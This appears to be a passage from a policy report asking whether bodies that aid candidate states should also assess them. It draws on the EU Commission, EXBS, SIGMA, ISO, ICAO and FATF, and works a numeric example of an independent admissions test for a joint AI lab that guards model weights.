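Some of the record suggests that helping candidates does not distort the Commission's judgement of them. In November 2025 the Commission called Georgia a candidate "in name only". A year later it lowered some of Serbia's grades and did not raise Bosnia and Herzegovina's grade in any chapter, although it had been paying for reforms in Bosnia for years. If giving aid were enough to make the Commission generous, Bosnia's grades should have risen.

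North Macedonia is a more troubling case. Every year from 2009 to 2014, the Commission recommended opening accession negotiations with the country. In 2015 the opposition released recordings of intercepted phone calls that pointed to electoral fraud and political interference in the courts. In its 2016 report, the Commission used the term "state capture". It had criticised the government in earlier reports without changing its recommendation.

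Aid may have had little to do with this. Greece was blocking the negotiations because of a dispute over the country's name, and the Commission had an interest in keeping the prospect of membership alive. The Commission would probably have faced the same pressure if another institution had managed the aid.

Politics also influenced the verdict on Bulgaria and Romania. In September 2006 the Commission concluded that both would be ready to join in January 2007, but it also put their courts under special monitoring. The accession treaty had already set the date and allowed a delay of only one year, so the Commission could hardly have recommended a longer one.

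In the latest grades, Montenegro's and Albania's averages each rose by about half a level in one year, as calculated by European Western Balkans, while the other four countries in the region gained much less. Both governments have worked hard to finish their negotiations, which may explain the whole gain. But these are also the two countries that EU leaders most want to admit soon, and political pressure on the grader would produce the same pattern.

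The cases suggest that the Commission can judge candidates severely, but finds this harder when its political leaders want a particular answer. The cases don show the separate effect of aid, because the Commission has both spent money and had political hopes in every candidate country. Specialists could grade the evidence for each chapter without knowing the country. If the Commission's grades were higher than theirs mainly where it had spent the most, aid would be the more likely cause of the difference.

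### The "neutral third party" in Georgia

The State Department instead hired an outside assessor, the Center for International Trade and Security at the University of Georgia. The department measured the progress of EXBS by how many countries the center judged to have met international standards. The White House called the center a "neutral third party".

In an undated announcement, apparently from about 2005, the University of Georgia described the centre's evaluation system as the acknowledged standard in the field. The centre had published evaluations of more than 40 countries and was assessing over 30 for the State Department. It also ran training and outreach. More than 90% of its operating budget came from private foundations and the US government.

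The following dates and funders of the centre's known activities bear on whether it also received American money to train foreign officials while it was assessing their countries.

| Date | Activity | Funder |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Help for officials in Asia and the former Soviet Union | John Merck Fund, a private foundation |
| 2003–2004 | First assessments for EXBS | State Department |
| March 2006 | Workshop in Tokyo for Indian, Chinese and Japanese companies | Japan Foundation |
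| From 2006 | Academy for officials and companies | Not named |
| After 2005 | Workshop for ten Kenyan delegates | EXBS |
| Later | Two-week course for nine Indian, Pakistani and Chinese officials | US Energy Department |

The earliest grant, recorded in the John Merck Fund's *University of Georgia Research Foundation* (2000), went to the university's research foundation. The centre presumably did the work, since it specialised in export controls. It therefore seems to have been helping officials before it began to assess their countries for the State Department.

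Where we know who paid for the early training, the money was private or Japanese. The University of Georgia's *UGA’s Center for International Trade and Security to train industry executives* describes the Tokyo workshop, which was also for companies, not governments. The university did not name a funder when it announced a session of the academy, which then met three times a year.

American funding is certain only for later courses. According to the University of Georgia's *UGA hosts Kenyan delegation in Washington, D.C*, EXBS sponsored the workshop for Kenya. The announcement is undated but names a State Department bureau that did not exist until 2005. In the year before the workshop, the centre had taught similar ones for Saudi Arabia, Dubai, Indonesia, Morocco, China and the Caribbean. The Energy Department's course, described in the University of Georgia's *CITS hosts DOE Export Control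 Fellows Program*, took place years after the assessments.

The evidence therefore shows that EXBS later paid its former assessor to train officials, but not that it did so in 2003 and 2004. The centre's budget doesn't rule this out, because the university combined foundation and government grants in a single figure.

The centre had a self-review problem in any case, because the State Department built the centre's recommendations into the aid plans and expected the centre to reassess the same countries later. If a country had followed the centre's advice and was still failing, the centre would have had to report that its own advice was poor or incomplete.

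The department that paid for the assessments also wanted good results. According to the White House, the department aimed to more than double the number of countries that met the standard between 2004 and 2006. The centre may have ignored the department's wishes, but outsiders could not easily have checked its verdicts. GAO found that the department's contractors supplied their results without the underlying data.

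A later arrangement brought the two roles even closer. In another undated announcement, CRDF Global, a non-profit contractor, reported that it had won a place on an EXBS contract worth up to $35 million. It can compete for tasks including training foreign officials, designing their courses, assessing their countries' control systems and assessing EXBS's own procedures. The State Department could avoid the conflict by never having one contractor both help and assess the same country, but the description of the contract mentions no such rule.

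A contractor in this position might also be too harsh, because it would earn more from a country that still needed courses than from one that no longer did. A lab should therefore not assume that a helper's bias always favours the candidate.

### SIGMA

SIGMA (Support for Improvement in Governance and Management) combines the roles more openly than any of these bodies. It is a joint programme of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the EU, which provides most of the programme's money. Since 1992 it has advised governments on civil-service law, budgets, procurement and audit. It also wrote the Principles of Public Administration, the standard candidates should meet, and measures how well they meet it. The Commission draws on these measurements in its annual reports.

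A single organisation can therefore write the standard, help a ministry draft a law to satisfy it and then score the law. This is practical because the advisers know exactly what the standard means, and candidates don't get one interpretation from a trainer and another from an inspector. Some ministries did get different interpretations when the EU and the United States both taught them export control.

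SIGMA reduces the risk of bias partly by publishing its indicators and explaining how it scores them. It uses official statistics and surveys of citizens and businesses as well as its experts' opinions. An adviser who helped write a procurement law might overrate the text, but she can't change how many companies report that tenders are rigged. SIGMA also has no say in who joins the EU.

These safeguards would be harder to copy in a joint AI lab. Companies can answer a survey about procurement, but nobody outside a vetting agency can say how well the agency checks people. A lab would also have to keep many of its findings secret, because publishing a member's weaknesses would help thieves.

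### How other institutions separate the roles

Companies that certify other companies work under much stricter rules. The main standard for those that certify management systems, such as a firm's procedures for information security, is ISO/IEC 17021-1, which is still in force but has been under routine review since October 2025 (ISO, 2015). The standard bars certifiers from selling advice on management systems to anyone. A person who has advised a client must normally wait at least two years before auditing that client.

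The standard does allow a certifier to teach general courses, as long as the trainer does not offer solutions for a particular client. During an audit, the auditor can point out a fault but should not tell the company how to fix it. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. These rules would suit a lab. Its assessors could explain to all candidates what a good access log looks like, but couldn't design one for a candidate they would later examine.

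The United States applies similar rules to companies that handle sensitive defence information. Private assessors check the companies' cybersecurity and must themselves meet another standard, ISO/IEC 17020, according to *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026), a notice from the American accreditation body ANAB. The defence programme's rules also bar assessors from examining companies they helped to prepare. The programme is probably the closest working parallel to a lab's admissions test, though its candidates are firms, not states.

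The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, is less strict. It audits how well governments supervise their airlines and airports and also provides technical assistance, but different parts of the organisation do the two tasks. Its auditors work from a standard list of questions, so they have less room for favouritism. A government can also get help elsewhere. In 2015 ICAO publicly announced a significant safety concern about Thailand, which then hired the consulting arm of the British aviation regulator. ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017, after checking the improvements.

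The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and uses mutual evaluations to assess countries. A country must go through one before it can join. Officials from other countries visit, examine the laws and judge how well they work in practice. All the members then discuss the draft report and can change its ratings before they adopt it. Most of the technical assistance comes from other bodies, including the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and individual donors.

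Mutual evaluation removes most of the self-review problem, but countries that assess others will later be assessed themselves, so they have some reason to be lenient. Debate among all the members helps, because a rival or a strict government can challenge a soft rating, but it also lets diplomats bargain over technical findings.

| Institution | Who assesses | Who helps | Main separation |
|---|---|---|---|
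| European Commission | Its enlargement department | The same department, with officials from member states | Member governments decide |
| SIGMA | SIGMA | SIGMA | It has no part in admission |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | The certifier | Outside consultants | The certifier may not give advice |
| ICAO | Its audit programme | Another part of ICAO, or outsiders | Different offices |
| FATF | Officials from other countries | Mostly other organisations | Different institutions |

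The strictest rules apply to private certifiers, which depend on their clients for income and have thousands of possible replacements. International bodies mix helping and judging more, probably because few people have the necessary expertise and most of those people already work for a government that gives aid. A lab would face the same shortage of experts.

### A hypothetical admissions test

In this invented example, a lab judges 200 candidate states, half of them ready for membership. That is far more candidates than a real lab would ever have, but it lets the results come out in whole countries. The assessors pass 90% of the ready candidates and 10% of the unready ones, so they admit 90 ready states and 10 unready ones, which means one new member in ten is unready.

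The lab then pays for aid, which raises the share of ready candidates to 75%. If the helpers also assess the candidates and pass 30% of the unready ones, the lab admits 135 ready and 15 unready states, so one in ten admitted states is again unready. If the assessors are independent and still pass only 10% of the unready candidates, the unready share of admitted states falls to 3.6%.

| Arrangement | Ready states admitted | Unready states admitted | Unready share of those admitted |
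|---|---|---|---|
| No aid, independent assessors | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Aid, helpers assess | 135 of 150 | 15 of 50 | 10% |
| Aid, independent assessors | 135 of 150 | 5 of 50 | 3.6% |
| Aid, independent but less well informed assessors | 120 of 150 | 10 of 50 | 7.7% |

The bias cancels the benefit because each changes the odds that a candidate is ready by a factor of three, in opposite directions. Without aid, the odds start at one to one, and a pass multiplies them by nine because 90% of ready candidates pass and only 10% of unready ones do. With aid, the odds start at three to one, but a pass from a lenient helper only triples them because 30% of unready candidates pass. In both cases, the odds after a pass are nine to one. When independent assessors judge the aided candidates, the odds after a pass are 27 to one.

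Unready states make up the same share of members in the first two rows, but the lab with helper-assessors admits 15 of them instead of 10. It also admits 45 more ready states. That would be a worthwhile trade-off in a trade agreement, but here each additional unready member is a security risk, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy of the model weights. To admit no more unready members than it would without aid, the lab would have to keep its helpers from passing more than 20% of unready candidates.

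The last row assumes that outside assessors understand the candidates less well than the helpers do, so they pass only 80% of the ready states and as many as 20% of the unready ones. The unready share is still lower than with biased helpers. But the assessors now turn away 30 ready states instead of 15, and those governments would have reason to complain.

The result depends on how biased the helpers are, and nobody has measured that for a lab. If helpers passed only 5% of unready candidates because they knew where to look, they would be better assessors than the outsiders. Separating the two roles therefore improves assessments only if working closely with a candidate distorts helpers' judgement more than it informs it. That is a guess, but it seems reasonable when a helper's reputation depends on the outcome of the assessment.

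Separation also doesn't prevent teaching to the test. Suppose the aid raises the share of candidates that are ready only to 60%, but coaching makes the unready ones look better, so independent assessors pass 20% of them. The assessors would admit 108 ready and 16 unready states. Almost 13% of the new members would be unready, which is worse than with no aid.

### What separation costs

Independent assessment would cost a fair amount relative to an aid package that a lab might sensibly fund. If six specialists worked for four weeks at €1,500 a day each, one assessment would cost €180,000. A baseline and a final assessment would add €360,000, or about a quarter, to the price of a €1.5 million training project. The proportion would be much smaller if the lab was also buying secure networks.

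Having separate trainers and assessors would also take up the candidate's staff time, which would be hardest for small states. A vetting office of five people would have to explain its work to the trainers and then again to the assessors, and it would process fewer clearances in those weeks.

Qualified assessors may be scarcer than money. Few specialists can test whether a network could withstand a leading intelligence service, and many of them work for governments or AI companies that might also be supplying the aid. A rule that excluded everyone who had ever met the candidate's officials could leave the lab with less capable assessors. The two-year wait for certifiers is a compromise, since some former advisers will still return as auditors.

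Assessors who didn't help a candidate can also be too strict. They will be blamed if they pass a state that later leaks the weights, but they will probably never hear about it if they fail a state that was ready. Helpers have the opposite incentive, which is one reason to let them comment on the findings before the members vote.

### An arrangement for a lab

A lab could separate helping candidates from judging them by giving the aid budget to a fund with its own staff and director. The fund should not count admissions as successes, since its staff would then have an interest in candidates passing, as the State Department did when it counted graduates. It could instead report whether offices were still using their new procedures a year after training ended.

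Before the fund spent anything, an outside team would assess the candidate's baseline. It might draw 50 clearance files at random, try to break into the ministry's network and record how long it took anyone to notice. The lab should own the full data, not just the scores. Otherwise a later team could not repeat the measurement, a problem EXBS discovered too late.

The final assessment should use the same kinds of test as the first, but different assessors. If the first team recommended improvements, it would be judging its own advice, as the Georgia centre was supposed to do. The team might also rely too heavily on its first impression of the candidate, which IESBA calls anchoring bias.

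Nobody who has advised a candidate should be a final assessor of it. This strict rule is practical because it applies to one country at a time, so a specialist who had trained Moldova's officials could still assess Albania's. Writing a candidate's vetting procedure should disqualify someone from assessing that candidate, but giving general lectures to officials from many countries need not.

The assessors could make coaching harder by choosing what to inspect and giving no warning. Suppose a fifth of an agency's files have serious faults. If the agency picks the 20 files the assessors see, it can show them 20 good ones. If the assessors pick 20 at random, the chance that all 20 are good is about 1%. Unannounced attempts to break into the agency's network would have the same advantage and would rely less on opinion.

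The lab would still want some of what the helpers know. The fund could give the assessors the facts about its work, such as what it bought and whom it trained, while keeping officials' private remarks confidential. It would need to make an exception for an immediate danger, such as a spy or an undiscovered break-in. The candidate should know about the exception from the start, although some officials would then say less.

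The members should pay the assessors from the general budget, on a contract that can't be ended over a single verdict. If the fund hired them, it could choose a more lenient team next time. Drawing the panel from several countries would make it harder for a candidate's closest ally or main rival to control the result.

The members would then vote after seeing the full assessment and any dissenting opinions. They could still admit failed candidates for political reasons. In the hypothetical example, independent assessors fail 60 of the aided candidates, 45 of which are unready. If the members admitted one in five of those 60, the share of admitted candidates that are unready would rise from 3.6% to 9.2%, almost as high as with no aid.

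For access to model weights, members should be able to reject a candidate that has passed its assessment, but not admit one that has failed. Forethought's plan has no such rule. Because it requires a two-thirds vote to reject a candidate, one lenient assessment could let in a state that falls short of the standards, unless most members were already suspicious.

A government that fails the assessment should be able to apply again, and to see enough of the findings to fix the faults. It could ask the fund for help, because the fund's staff would not be the people who had failed it. The assessors should also assess members again after admission, because members will change their staff and software. The founders should have to pass the same test.
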